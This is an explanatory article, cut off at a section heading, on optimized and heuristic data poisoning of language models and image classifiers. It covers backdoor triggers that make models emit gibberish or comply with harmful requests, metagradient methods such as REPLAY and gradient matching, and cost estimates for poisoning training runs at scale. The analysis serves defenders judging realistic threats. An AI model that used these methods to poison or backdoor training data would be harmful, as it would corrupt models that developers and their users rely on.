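# Optimized data poisoning at foundation-model scale, and what tests with simpler poisons show

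## Data poisoning, and the difference between optimized and heuristic poisons

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples so that the trained model behaves in a way its developer did not intend. The added or altered data is called the poison. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that generated signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Large language models have made data poisoning a more important subject because they learn from more text than anyone could read, much of it written by strangers.

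An attacker can write a poison by hand or with a template, guessing what the model will learn from it. An attacker can also compute a poison by working out how each small change to it would affect the trained model, then adjusting it accordingly. Whether computed poisons are practical against the largest models matters for defense as well as attack, because a filter that catches handwritten poisons may not catch computed ones.

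### Where outsiders' data enters training

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous amount of text. NIST cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets, might need 11 trillion tokens. Developers get most of this text by scraping the web, so anyone who can publish a page has some chance of contributing to it. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, and an attacker can buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) lists short-lived edits to Wikipedia as another route.

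Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. The developer first trains the model to imitate example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then uses human comparisons between answers to push it towards the preferred ones, often through a reward model that learns to score answers as people would. Outsiders can contribute to this data as workers or volunteers. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, point out that fine-tuning data often comes from external contractors and that an attacker could become one, though they add that the practicality of this route is less well studied than that of poisoning through the web. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) models a separate attack on each stage, so one model may be poisoned several times in a row.

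Company disclosures describe the same mixture of sources. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists web crawlers and private third-party datasets. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also reports synthetic data generated by other models, and says it removes duplicates and filters what it collects.

### What the attacker wants

*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, sorts poisoning attacks by their goal. One goal is a general loss of accuracy. A current example is Poison Fountain, a campaign described in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). It gives website owners links to faulty code, which they can hide in their pages for AI crawlers to collect. Its organizers say openly that they want to damage AI systems, but nobody has yet shown that the campaign does so.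 An inherent weakness of such attacks is that a large drop in accuracy shows up in the developer's ordinary performance tests.

Other attackers want one targeted error, such as making the model misread a particular stop sign as a speed limit sign while it handles every other sign correctly. Ordinary tests will miss this error unless they include that stop sign.

A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a patch on an image or a phrase in a prompt. The attacker therefore needs some influence over both the training data and the later input. In a language model, the hidden behaviour can be anything the model can write, such as gibberish, insecure code, or compliance with requests it would otherwise refuse. The trigger can also be a whole task. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for poisoned instruction data, counts an attack as successful if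 the model includes the attacker's content in its answers on the chosen task, keeps that content out of other tasks, and answers those other tasks about as well as a model trained on clean data.

### The bilevel problem

These goals fit a single mathematical template, which the surveys state in slightly different notation and which *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) carries over to today's large models:

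$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{C}} \; L_{\text{adv}}\big(\theta^{\star}(P)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^{\star}(P) \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\, D \cup P)$$

Here $P$ is the poison, and $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of poisons the attacker may use, for instance at most 100 documents, or images that differ only slightly from real ones. $D$ is the clean data, and $D \cup P$ is the clean data plus the poison. $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters. $L_{\text{train}}$ is the training loss, which is low when the model fits its data well, and "arg min" means the parameters that minimize this loss. So $\theta^{\star}(P)$ is the trained model, which depends on $P$. $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's loss, which is low when the trained model does what the attacker wants.

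Only $L_{\text{adv}}$ depends on the attacker's goal. If the goal is to lower accuracy overall, $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the negative of the model's loss on clean test data. If the goal is one targeted error, it is the loss on the target input paired with the wrong answer. For a backdoor, it has two parts: one is low when the model gives the attacker's output on inputs with the trigger, and the other is low when the model behaves normally on inputs without it.

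This is a bilevel problem because one optimization sits inside another. To score a candidate poison, the attacker needs $\theta^{\star}(P)$, and finding it requires training a model. According to *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020), early work avoided this difficulty by attacking simple models whose training problem has an exact solution. The simplest case can be worked by hand.

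### One slope and one poison point

Suppose the victim fits a straight line through the origin, $y = \theta x$. The model has one parameter, the slope. The clean data are three points: (1, 1), (2, 1) and (2, 3). Least squares chooses the slope with the smallest sum of squared errors, and the answer is the sum of the products $xy$ divided by the sum of the squares $x^2$:

$$\theta = \frac{1 + 2 + 6}{1 + 4 + 4} = \frac{9}{9} = 1$$

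The attacker now adds one point with input 3 and a label $y_p$ of their choosing. Each sum gains a term:

$$\theta^{\star}(y_p) = \frac{9 + 3y_p}{9 + 9} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{y_p}{6} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta^{\star}}{dy_p} = \frac{1}{6}$$

A label of 3 lies on the clean line and leaves the slope at 1. Each unit added to the label raises the slope by 1/6. This derivative already accounts for the victim's retraining, because the formula gives the refitted slope for any label.

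Suppose the attacker wants a slope of 2. Their loss is $L_{\text{adv}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta^{\star} - 2)^2$, and by the chain rule its derivative with respect to the label $y_p$ is $(\theta^{\star} - 2)/6$. At $y_p = 3$ this equals −1/6, so raising the label lowers the loss. The derivative reaches zero at $y_p = 9$, where the refitted slope is 2.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) call this kind of derivative a metagradient in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*. They treat training as a function $\mathcal{A}$ that turns a training setup $z$ into a model, and let $\phi$ be any differentiable measure of that model's behaviour. The metagradient is the gradient of $\phi(\mathcal{A}(z))$ with respect to $z$. In the example, $z$ is the poison's label, $\mathcal{A}$ is least squares, and $\phi$ is either the slope or the attacker's loss.

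Most models have no closed formula for $\theta^{\star}$, but if training reaches a well-behaved minimum, calculus still supplies the derivative. With a missing minus sign restored, the expression that Zhao and colleagues give amounts to

$$\frac{d\theta^{\star}}{dP} = -\big(\nabla^2_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big)^{-1} \, \nabla_{P}\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}$$

The first factor is the inverse of the training loss's curvature, which measures how sharply the loss rises as the parameters move away from their trained values. The second measures how much the gradient of the loss with respect to those parameters changes when the poison changes. For the fitted line (with the loss taken as half the sum of squared errors), the curvature is 18 and the second factor is −3, which gives 1/6 again. In a neural network, the curvature is a matrix with a row and a column for every parameter, which is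 the first reason the attack requires so much computation.

### Heuristic poisons and direct injection

An attacker can choose a poison without calculus. To teach the model a slope of 2, the obvious poison is a point on the line $y = 2x$, such as (3, 6). One such point raises the slope to 1.5, and nine copies raise it to 1.9. No number of copies raises it all the way to 2, because the clean points still pull it down.

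The point (3, 6) is a heuristic poison because someone wrote it by hand, template or rule, without computing its effect on the trained model. It is specifically a direct injection, a heuristic poison that openly shows the behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn. Direct injection suits language models because they learn to continue text, so the attacker can supply text that continues in the desired way. In the main experiments of Souly and colleagues, each poisoned pretraining document consisted of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then random tokens. 250 of these documents were enough to teach models of up to 13 billion parameters to produce gibberish after the trigger. In the same team's fine-tuning experiments, the poison paired a harmful question and a trigger with an answer that complied.

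Some heuristic poisons are less obvious. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Usunier and colleagues (2025) tried to make a language model answer a secret prompt with a secret response. For one of their comparison methods, they inserted pairs of tokens, one from the prompt and one from the response, into otherwise random text. This method is heuristic because it follows a fixed rule and computes nothing about training, but no single example contains the whole prompt and response.

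An optimized poison is one whose content an algorithm has adjusted to increase its estimated effect on the trained model, even if the estimate is crude. Surveys draw the line between optimized and heuristic poisons in different places, and feature collision is hard to classify. This method alters a training image until a network represents it internally in almost the same way as the target image. Goldblum and colleagues regard every method that does not tackle the bilevel problem directly as a heuristic approach to it, including feature collision. Cinà and colleagues also call feature collision a heuristic strategy, but they list it among the perturbations that an attacker finds by solving an optimization problem. The second grouping is more useful for judging a defense, because the defender faces data that an algorithm has tuned, however roughly it estimated the effect.

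### Why an attacker might still optimize

Preset triggers take less computation to make than optimized perturbations, but Cinà and colleagues warn that they may work less well and be easier to detect. The evidence for this comes mostly from image classifiers, and the advantage of optimized perturbations depends on the attacker's goal.

Optimizing a poison may help conceal the attacker's goal. Bouaziz and colleagues found that the most effective way to implant their secret was to put the full sequence into the training data. This was also the easiest attack to defeat, since a developer could filter the sequence out. Their optimized poisons were less effective, but they never contained the sequence and so did not reveal it.

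Another reason applies when the attacker does not control the labels, as when human annotators label images or antivirus engines label files. The attacker can then change only the inputs, and must leave each example with a label that looks correct. Researchers call this clean-label poisoning. The fitted line gives a rough idea of how much harder this makes the attack. If the poison's label is fixed at 3 and the attacker can move only its input, the best single point lifts the slope to about 1.21, and reaching 2 takes eight points, all at an input of 0.75. NIST likewise notes that clean-label backdoors typically need more poisoned examples. Pretraining text has no separate labels, so the nearest equivalent to a clean-label poison is a document that a reader would accept as ordinary.

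Optimization can also reduce the number of examples an attacker needs. When the attacker could choose any label, one computed point did what no number of copies of (3, 6) could. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) looks for the smallest number of human judgements to reverse in preference data to steer a model to the attacker's chosen behaviour. The approach works best when the dataset is much larger than the number of features the reward model uses, because the attacker can then exploit redundancy in the data. The incentive to optimize looks weaker for pretraining backdoors, since a few hundred handwritten documents can already suffice.

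These aims can also conflict. The computed point (3, 9) lies twice as far from the clean line as the handwritten (3, 6), so using fewer examples made the poison easier to spot. An optimizer accounts only for what $L_{\text{adv}}$ and $\mathcal{C}$ specify, so an attacker who wants a poison that is both small and inconspicuous has to include both requirements in the optimization problem.

### A capable attacker outside the training run

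How well poisoning works depends on what the attacker knows. NIST distinguishes white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, including its training data, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing, with a range of gray-box cases in between. An outsider trying to poison a large developer's model falls between the extremes. They will not have the full dataset, but they can learn a good deal about how developers build these systems from papers and openly released models.

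The attacker worth planning against is capable and well resourced. They know the type of architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the kinds of data and the order of the training stages. They also know which defense the developer uses and can design the poison around it, which makes the attack adaptive. They can train or download suitable surrogate models, which stand in for the victim while they craft the poison. They cannot see or control the victim's weights, its random starting point, the order in which examples arrive or the training code. *PoisonForge* limits control in much the same way, allowing its attacker only to insert a small number of examples. The data owner in *Winter Soldier* knows only the victim's tokenizer and architecture when crafting the poison.

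This attacker has neither $D$ nor the victim's $\theta^{\star}(P)$, both of which appear in the bilevel problem. They have to collect their own data, train a surrogate model on it, and use both to compute the poison. They then hope the poison transfers to a model trained on different clean data from a different random initialization.

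## What it would cost to optimize poisons through a full training run

To optimize a poison, an attacker needs the metagradient of their loss. A formula gave it for the fitted line, but for a neural network the attacker must either work backwards through the training steps or derive it from the condition that a fully trained model satisfies. Both methods are exact when their assumptions hold, but they require a very large amount of computation for large language models.

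### Working backwards through training

Training is a long chain of small updates. Let $s_t$ be the optimizer state after $t$ steps, meaning the model's parameters plus whatever the optimizer remembers from earlier steps. Adam, a common optimizer for language models, remembers two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient and one of the squared gradient. If $h_t$ is the update at step $t$ and $P$ is the poison, then

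$$s_{t+1} = h_t(s_t, P) \quad \text{for } t = 0, \dots, T-1$$

The attacker's loss depends on the final state $s_T$. The poison can affect that state through any step that uses it, so the chain rule gives one term for each step:

$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{dP} = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial P} \qquad \text{where} \qquad \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial s_t} = \frac{\partial L_{\text{adv}}}{\partial s_{t+1}} \cdot \frac{\partial h_t}{\partial s_t}$$

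In the sum, $\partial h_t / \partial P$ is the direct effect of the poison on one update, which is zero if the update's batch contains no poison. The other factor is the sensitivity of the attacker's loss to the state that the update produced. The equation on the right gives each sensitivity in terms of the one after it, so the calculation, called unrolling, starts at the last step and works back to the first.

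The fitted line shows how the terms add up. Suppose gradient descent finds the slope, with the poison at input 3 and a learning rate of 1/36. Each step is then

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \tfrac{1}{36}\big(18\theta_t - 9 - 3y_p\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\theta_t + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{12}y_p$$

The last step contributes 1/12 to the derivative of the slope with respect to the label. The step before it contributes 1/24, because the final step halves its effect, and the one before that contributes 1/48. Over many steps the sum approaches 1/6, the value the exact formula gave.

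One backward pass computes the derivative for every part of the poison, but it needs the training states in reverse order. Ordinary automatic differentiation software would save the result of every operation, which Engstrom and colleagues note takes terabytes even for a toy model of handwritten digits. Saving only the optimizer states and recomputing the operations within each step takes much less space, but the number of saved states still grows with the length of training.

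An attacker could avoid storage by carrying the derivatives forward as training proceeds. The amount of computation then grows with the number of adjustable values in the poison. If the poison is 250 documents of 1,000 tokens each, and the model represents each token by 5,120 numbers, the poison has about 1.3 billion adjustable values.

### Working from the finished model

Implicit differentiation ignores the path and uses only the end point. At a minimum of the training loss, the gradient with respect to the parameters is zero:

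$$\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}\big(\theta^{\star}(P), P\big) = 0$$

This holds for every choice of poison, so its derivative with respect to $P$ is zero as well. Writing $H$ for the curvature matrix $\nabla^2_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}$ (the Hessian), that gives

$$H \, \frac{d\theta^{\star}}{dP} + \nabla_P \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}} = 0$$

Solving for $d\theta^{\star}/dP$ yields the expression that Zhao and colleagues give, and multiplying by the gradient of the attacker's loss yields the metagradient:

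$$\frac{dL_{\text{adv}}}{dP} = -\big(\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adv}}\big)^{\top} H^{-1} \, \nabla_P \nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{train}}$$

The attacker has to store only the final parameters, but inverting $H$ directly is impractical. For a model with 13 billion parameters, $H$ has $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ entries, which would take up nearly 700 exabytes at four bytes each. Software can instead multiply $H$ by a vector without forming the matrix, and an iterative solver can use these products to find $H^{-1}\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adv}}$. Each exact product still requires a pass over all the training data, so practical methods estimate $H$ from a sample or replace it with something simpler.

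The formula's assumptions are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Its guarantees hold when the loss is strongly convex (bowl-shaped with a single minimum), and Engstrom and colleagues point out that extensions to neural networks lose them. The formula also assumes that the gradient has reached zero, but developers usually stop pretraining long before that, when they have used their budget of tokens. And because the formula contains only the loss, and not the learning rate or the order of the data, it gives a poisoned document the same estimated influence whether the document appeared in the first hour of training or the last.

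### REPLAY: recomputing states instead of storing them

Engstrom and colleagues introduced an algorithm called REPLAY that reduces the memory needed for exact unrolling enough to make it practical. The memory at stake can be estimated for a model with 13 billion parameters, the size of the largest one that Souly and colleagues pretrained. At 20 training tokens per parameter, it would train on 260 billion tokens, which is 65,000 steps if each batch has 4 million tokens. Adam's state is three 32-bit numbers per parameter, or 12 bytes, so one state occupies 156 gigabytes. Storing the states from all the steps would take about 10 petabytes.

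REPLAY relies on determinism. If the attacker fixes the starting parameters, the order of the data and every other source of randomness, then rerunning training from a saved state reproduces the later states exactly. The attacker can therefore delete most states and recompute each one when the backward pass reaches it. The algorithm organizes this as a tree in which every node has $k$ children. With $k = 40$, the example run goes as follows:

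1. Run the training and save the state at the start of each of 40 segments, which are 1,625 steps long.
2. Go back to the start of the last segment and rerun it, saving a state about every 41 steps.
3. Rerun the last 41 steps and keep every state.
4. Differentiate backwards through those 41 steps, delete their states, and repeat from step 3 with the 41 steps before them.
5. When a whole segment is finished, delete its checkpoints and repeat from step 2 with the segment before it.

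The tree has three levels because $40^3$ is 64,000, close to the number of steps. At any moment REPLAY holds at most 40 states for each level, so 120 states, or 19 terabytes, replace the 10 petabytes. In general it stores about $k \log_k(T)$ states and executes the training run $1 + \log_k(T)$ times, which here means one ordinary run and three replays. (Saving the first set of checkpoints during the ordinary run would make one replay unnecessary.)

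A larger $k$ requires more storage but less computation. With $k = 2$, the attacker would store only 32 states but run training 17 times. With $k = 255$, they would run it three times and store 510 states, about 80 terabytes. *GUILD* (2026), a method for collecting demonstrations to train a control policy, uses REPLAY to save memory in the same way.

The attacker must differentiate each training step as well as replay it. A training step contains a backward pass, which computes the gradient of the training loss. Differentiating the step means taking a backward pass over that backward pass, and Engstrom and colleagues estimate that this needs two to three times the operations of the original. Their implementation also needs 32-bit arithmetic, which is slower on current chips than the 16-bit formats common in pretraining, and it cannot use the specialized software that speeds up ordinary training.

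Their largest applications used models of up to 2 billion parameters to choose training data, and did not differentiate through a whole pretraining run. In one of these experiments, the model trained for 3,125 steps, but the adjustable data weights were only introduced at step 2,800, so they had to differentiate through only the last 325 steps. In another, a fine-tuning run, they differentiated through 150 steps.

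### When the exact derivative is useless

Even a correct metagradient may not help improve a poison. When Engstrom and colleagues applied REPLAY to standard training routines, the metagradients were often infinite and generally unhelpful.

The recursion for the sensitivities shows one way this can happen. Each step backwards multiplies the sensitivity by $\partial h_t / \partial s_t$. If that factor were 1.01 at every one of 65,000 steps, the product would be about $10^{281}$, far above the largest number that 32-bit arithmetic can represent. If it were 0.99, the product would be about $10^{-284}$, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. In a real network the factor is a matrix that changes from step to step, but the product can grow or shrink out of range in a similar way.

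Adam can also produce infinite metagradients, because it divides each update by the square root of the average squared gradient, and the slope of a square root is infinite at zero. This can happen for a parameter whose gradients have been zero, even though its training proceeds normally.

Even a finite derivative can be misleading. It describes the effect of a vanishingly small change to the data, but an attacker has to make changes large enough to matter. If the outcome of training varies erratically as the data change, the derivative is a poor predictor of the effect of even slightly larger changes.

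Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth if its metagradients change slowly enough to be useful. They test this by training three times: on the original data, on data shifted slightly in a random direction, and on data shifted twice as far. For each parameter, they check whether the second half of the shift moved the trained value in the same direction as the first half. A weighted average of the agreements gives a score between −1 and 1. To improve the score, they try a fixed set of changes to the training setup and keep the best combination.

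For a small image classifier, the useful changes included a wider network, normalization layers before the activation functions instead of after them, and a smaller scale for the final output. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly. For Adam, the useful change was adding a small constant under the square root, which keeps the root's slope finite. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025), a method for predicting the effect of removing training data, uses a simpler workaround. It trains normally for a few hundred steps, then treats the result as the starting point. The derivative then leaves out the effect of any data the model saw before that point. In a 65,000-step run, that would be a small share of the data, if a few hundred steps were still enough at that scale.

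Attackers can make these changes to their own surrogate model but not to the victim. A poison computed on the smooth surrogate therefore has to work on an ordinary model. In the image experiment by Engstrom and colleagues, the poison did work on an ordinary model, but less well.

### An illustrative bill

A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training at six operations per parameter per token: two for the forward pass and four for the backward pass. One run of the 13-billion-parameter example then takes

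$$6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (260 \times 10^9) \approx 2 \times 10^{22} \text{ operations}$$

The backward pass accounts for two-thirds of a training run's compute, so the backward-over-backward passes add the equivalent of 1.3 to 2 runs. Adding the four executions that REPLAY requires brings the total for one metagradient to about 5.3 to 6 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom report 3 to 5 runs in practice, on much smaller problems.

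The attacker has to compute a new metagradient for each update of the poison, because changing the poison changes the whole course of training. An optimization with 100 updates would take as much compute as 530 to 600 training runs, or about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ operations.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a yardstick for the largest models. It puts most Claude models released in 2026 below $10^{26}$ operations, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a forum post citing an Anthropic researcher, says that this bound includes the training that follows pretraining.

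The table applies the same method to four runs, counting each metagradient as 5.5 training runs. The prices are only rough guides to scale. They assume a rented chip sustains $2 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second and costs two dollars an hour.

| Training run to differentiate | Operations for one run | Operations for 100 updates | Approximate price of 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning 13 billion parameters on 100 million tokens | $8 \times 10^{18}$ | $4 \times 10^{21}$ | 12,000 dollars |
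| Pretraining 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens | $1.2 \times 10^{20}$ | $7 \times 10^{22}$ | 200,000 dollars |
| Pretraining 13 billion parameters on 260 billion tokens | $2 \times 10^{22}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 30 million dollars |
| A run at Kaplan's bound | $10^{26}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{28}$ | 150 billion dollars |

On these figures, no outsider could optimize a poison exactly through a frontier-scale run. It would cost too much, and it would also take too long, because each update has to wait for the one before it. If a single frontier run took two months, 100 updates would take more than 90 years. A state or a large company could afford to optimize a poison through a 13-billion-parameter run, and almost any serious attacker could afford to do so through fine-tuning. An attacker interested in a larger model could compute the poison on a 1-billion-parameter surrogate for a few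 hundred thousand dollars, but would not know whether it still worked on the larger model.

The assumption of 100 updates matters as much as any other in this estimate. An attacker needs fewer updates if each derivative remains accurate over a larger change to the data. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tested this by predicting how removing random training examples would change a model's loss on particular inputs, then retraining without those examples to check. For an image classifier with 10 million parameters, the correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.91 when they removed 1% of the data and 0.78 when they removed 5%. For a language model with 92 million parameters, it stayed above 0.99 in both cases, although the test covered only fine-tuning, on 2,048 short passages. These results suggest that an attacker might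 be able to take large steps, but removing an example is a simpler change than rewriting it, and pretraining uses far more data than this fine-tuning did.

An attacker who wants to influence many prompts usually still needs only one replay per update, because the attacker's loss is usually a weighted combination of predictions, such as the average over 1,000 prompts that contain the trigger. Chen and colleagues show that a single replay can handle any such combination. They treat the need for a separate replay for every prediction as a serious computational burden because they want to trace each prediction individually.

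### What the approximations save

Most attacks on neural networks have used something cheaper than the exact metagradient. The approximations differ in how much of training they leave out.

The attacker can **unroll only the last few training steps**, stopping the backward pass there and ignoring everything earlier. On the fitted line, the last two steps give a derivative of 1/8, three-quarters of the true 1/6. With a learning rate 50 times smaller, they give only 2% of the true derivative, because each step has a small effect and the result builds up over hundreds of steps.

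This method can also take a lot of compute. MetaPoison, an attack on image classifiers, unrolled two steps at a time and averaged the results over 24 models at different stages of training. *Witches' Brew* (Geiping, Fowl and colleagues, 2020) estimated that this took as much compute as nearly 8,900 epochs of ordinary training, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. The estimate multiplies three steps (two unrolled and one clean), a factor of two for the extra differentiation, 60 updates and 24 models, then adds the compute for pretraining the models. Language model pretraining often makes about one pass through its data, so copying this recipe exactly would take as much compute as thousands of pretraining runs, more than REPLAY. Most of that compute goes to processing the entire dataset for every update. An attacker could instead unroll two steps on single batches, starting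 from checkpoints saved during one surrogate run.

**Gradient matching.** Geiping and colleagues avoid unrolling altogether. They take one trained surrogate with parameters $\theta$, hold it fixed, and adjust the poison to minimize

$$1 - \cos\!\Big(\nabla_{\theta} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta), \; \sum_{i} \nabla_{\theta}\, \ell(x_i; \theta)\Big)$$

where $\ell(x_i; \theta)$ is the training loss on poisoned example $x_i$. The value is zero when the combined gradient of the poison points in exactly the same direction as the gradient of the attacker's loss. A victim that takes a training step on the poison then also takes a step towards the attacker's goal. Ideally the match would hold at every set of parameters the victim passes through, but the attacker enforces it at only one.

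Each update differentiates the poison's gradient once and uses only the poisoned examples, so the attacker does not need the full training set. In image experiments, Geiping and colleagues needed one pretrained model and about as much time as one epoch of training. For 250 poisoned documents of 1,000 tokens each and a 13-billion-parameter surrogate, 100 updates would take roughly $5 \times 10^{18}$ operations, or about 1/4,000 of the training run.

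An **influence function** applies the implicit formula to estimate how the model would change if one training example counted slightly more or less. To make this practical for language models, researchers often use EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). As *IF-GUIDE* (2025) explains, EK-FAC assumes that different layers do not interact and that, within a layer, the incoming activations are independent of the gradients coming back.

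Those assumptions break the huge curvature matrix into small pieces. A layer that multiplies its input by a 5,120 by 5,120 table of weights has 26 million parameters, so its exact block of the curvature matrix has almost $7 \times 10^{14}$ entries. EK-FAC replaces the block with a Kronecker product of two 5,120 by 5,120 matrices, one summarizing the activations and the other the gradients. Together they have 52 million entries, and inverting the product requires inverting only these two small matrices. The method breaks each small matrix into its principal directions (an eigendecomposition), then uses data to remeasure the curvature along the combined directions, which is the correction in its name. *SocialHarmBench* (2025), which uses the method to trace harmful answers to training data, notes that one decomposition can be reused for many queries.

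For a single query, this preparation may take more time than it saves. Ilyas and Engstrom calculated an exact metagradient for one test image in 15 minutes on one chip, and found that EK-FAC was 20 to 100 times slower. The preparation would take a smaller share of the total computation if an attacker reused the same curvature for every update, or estimated it from a small part of a very large dataset.

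The table below compares the methods on the 13-billion-parameter example. It leaves out the compute needed to train the surrogate, which is one training run, or nothing if the attacker can download a suitable model. The EK-FAC figure holds only if 100 million tokens are enough to estimate the curvature.

| Method | What it takes into account | Cost of 100 updates, in training runs |
|---|---|---|
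| Exact metagradient with REPLAY | All 65,000 steps | 530 to 600 |
| Two unrolled steps, averaged over 24 checkpoints | Two steps from each checkpoint | About 0.2 |
| Two unrolled steps, one checkpoint | Two steps | Under 0.01 |
| Influence function with EK-FAC | Approximate curvature at one set of parameters | About 0.001 |
| Gradient matching | Gradients at one set of parameters | Under 0.001 |

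Approximations take far less computation, but their estimates can be poor. Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the data used to fine-tune a 2-billion-parameter language model. Predictions from exact metagradients had a correlation of 0.97 with the results of retraining, while those from EK-FAC and another approximation were no better than guesses. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several other studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to the effects of changing a language model's data. However, rough estimates are enough for an attacker if they point in a useful direction more often than not, and the attacker can check the result by training a small model on the finished poison.

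### What more computing power does not supply

Even an attacker with enough compute for any of these methods would still have to turn a derivative into text. The metagradient treats each token as a list of numbers and gives the best direction for a small change to them. But a document can't contain a slightly altered token, so the attacker has to replace the token with a different one, which is a much larger change. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token document allows 50 million single replacements. One metagradient can rank all of them, but the ranking assumes small changes, so the attacker has to retrain the model to find out whether a particular replacement works.

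Engstrom and colleagues handle discrete choices by giving each example an adjustable weight and differentiating with respect to the weights. An attacker could do the same by writing a large pool of candidate documents and using the metagradient to choose which ones to publish. This avoids editing individual tokens, but it limits the poison to documents the attacker thought to write.

Every method in the table also computes its answer for a surrogate trained on the attacker's guess at the victim's data, and the exact method is exact only for that surrogate. Ilyas and Engstrom distinguish the effect of data on one specific run from its average effect over many runs, and point out that averaging exact results over random seeds gives the average effect. An attacker wants that average because the victim's run will be a new one. Using ten surrogates would cost ten times as much and make the result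 depend less on the randomness of a single run, but if all ten used the wrong mixture of data, the average would carry the same error.

A poison placed in pretraining data must also survive the later stages of training. Much of the finished model's behaviour comes from these stages, which the attacker cannot observe. Radar Digital illustrates how much they can change a model with Kaplan's data, in which three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. An attacker can imitate the later stages on a surrogate model and try to differentiate through them too. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model learns from text that it samples itself, and sampling each token is another discrete choice to which the chain rule does not directly apply.

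## Experiments that optimized poisons for image classifiers

An attacker who poisons images avoids the problem of discrete tokens, because a pixel can change by a small amount. Most of what researchers believe about optimized poisons comes from work on image classifiers, and the best-known experiments date from 2012 to 2021. Those experiments are dated, since the models were tiny by today's standards, but they led to two conflicting beliefs. One is that neural networks resist poisoning, and the other is that nearly invisible changes to a small share of the training data can make a network misclassify an image the attacker chooses.

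### Exact gradients for simple models

*Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) derives the exact gradient for a classifier trained to a true minimum. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest margin between them, subject to a penalty for training points that fall inside the margin or on the wrong side. After training, each point lies outside the margin, lies exactly on its edge, or violates it. If the attacker moves the poison slightly, no point changes group, and the boundary shifts just enough to keep the edge points on the edge. This requirement gives a small system of linear equations, with one unknown for each edge point and one for the boundary's offset. The solution is the derivative of the boundary with respect to the poison.

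They tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. The attacker took an image of one digit, gave it the other digit's label, and adjusted its pixels step by step to raise the classifier's error on a separate set of images. In the example runs, one such image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%, far more than the wrong label did by itself. The changes were visible, with the lower part of the 7 straightening until it resembled a 1. This attacker also knew all the training data, and a single image made up 1% of it.

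In *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, Muñoz-González, Paudice and colleagues (2017) tried to extend the approach to neural networks. Inverting the curvature matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of parameters, so they instead unrolled a shortened training run, of 60 to 200 steps in most experiments. To avoid storing the intermediate states, they ran gradient descent in reverse, starting from the final parameters and adding back each step that training had subtracted.

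This method, back-gradient descent, does not reverse training exactly. Each training step used the gradient at the earlier parameters, which the attacker no longer has, so the reverse step has to use the gradient at the later ones. In the fitted-line example, with a learning rate of 1/36, each training step halves the distance to the final slope. The reverse step should double that distance but only multiplies it by 1.5. With a learning rate 50 times smaller, the error is one part in 10,000 per step, but it accumulates over a long run. Engstrom and colleagues give this inexact reversal as one reason for recomputing states in REPLAY.

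Back-gradient descent worked well on simple classifiers. On handwritten digits, it nearly doubled the error of logistic regression with poisons making up less than 6% of the data. On a convolutional network with more than 450,000 parameters, adding 10 optimized poisons to 1,000 images of three digits raised the error slightly, but not significantly. In the same setting, random mislabelling raised logistic regression's error from 2% to only 2.1%, while poisons optimized for that model raised it to 4.3%. These optimized poisons had no effect on the network.

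Muñoz-González and colleagues concluded that deep networks seemed more resilient, though they called the experiments preliminary. Another possible explanation for the result was that the optimization had failed to find poisons that would work.

### MetaPoison: two steps through many networks

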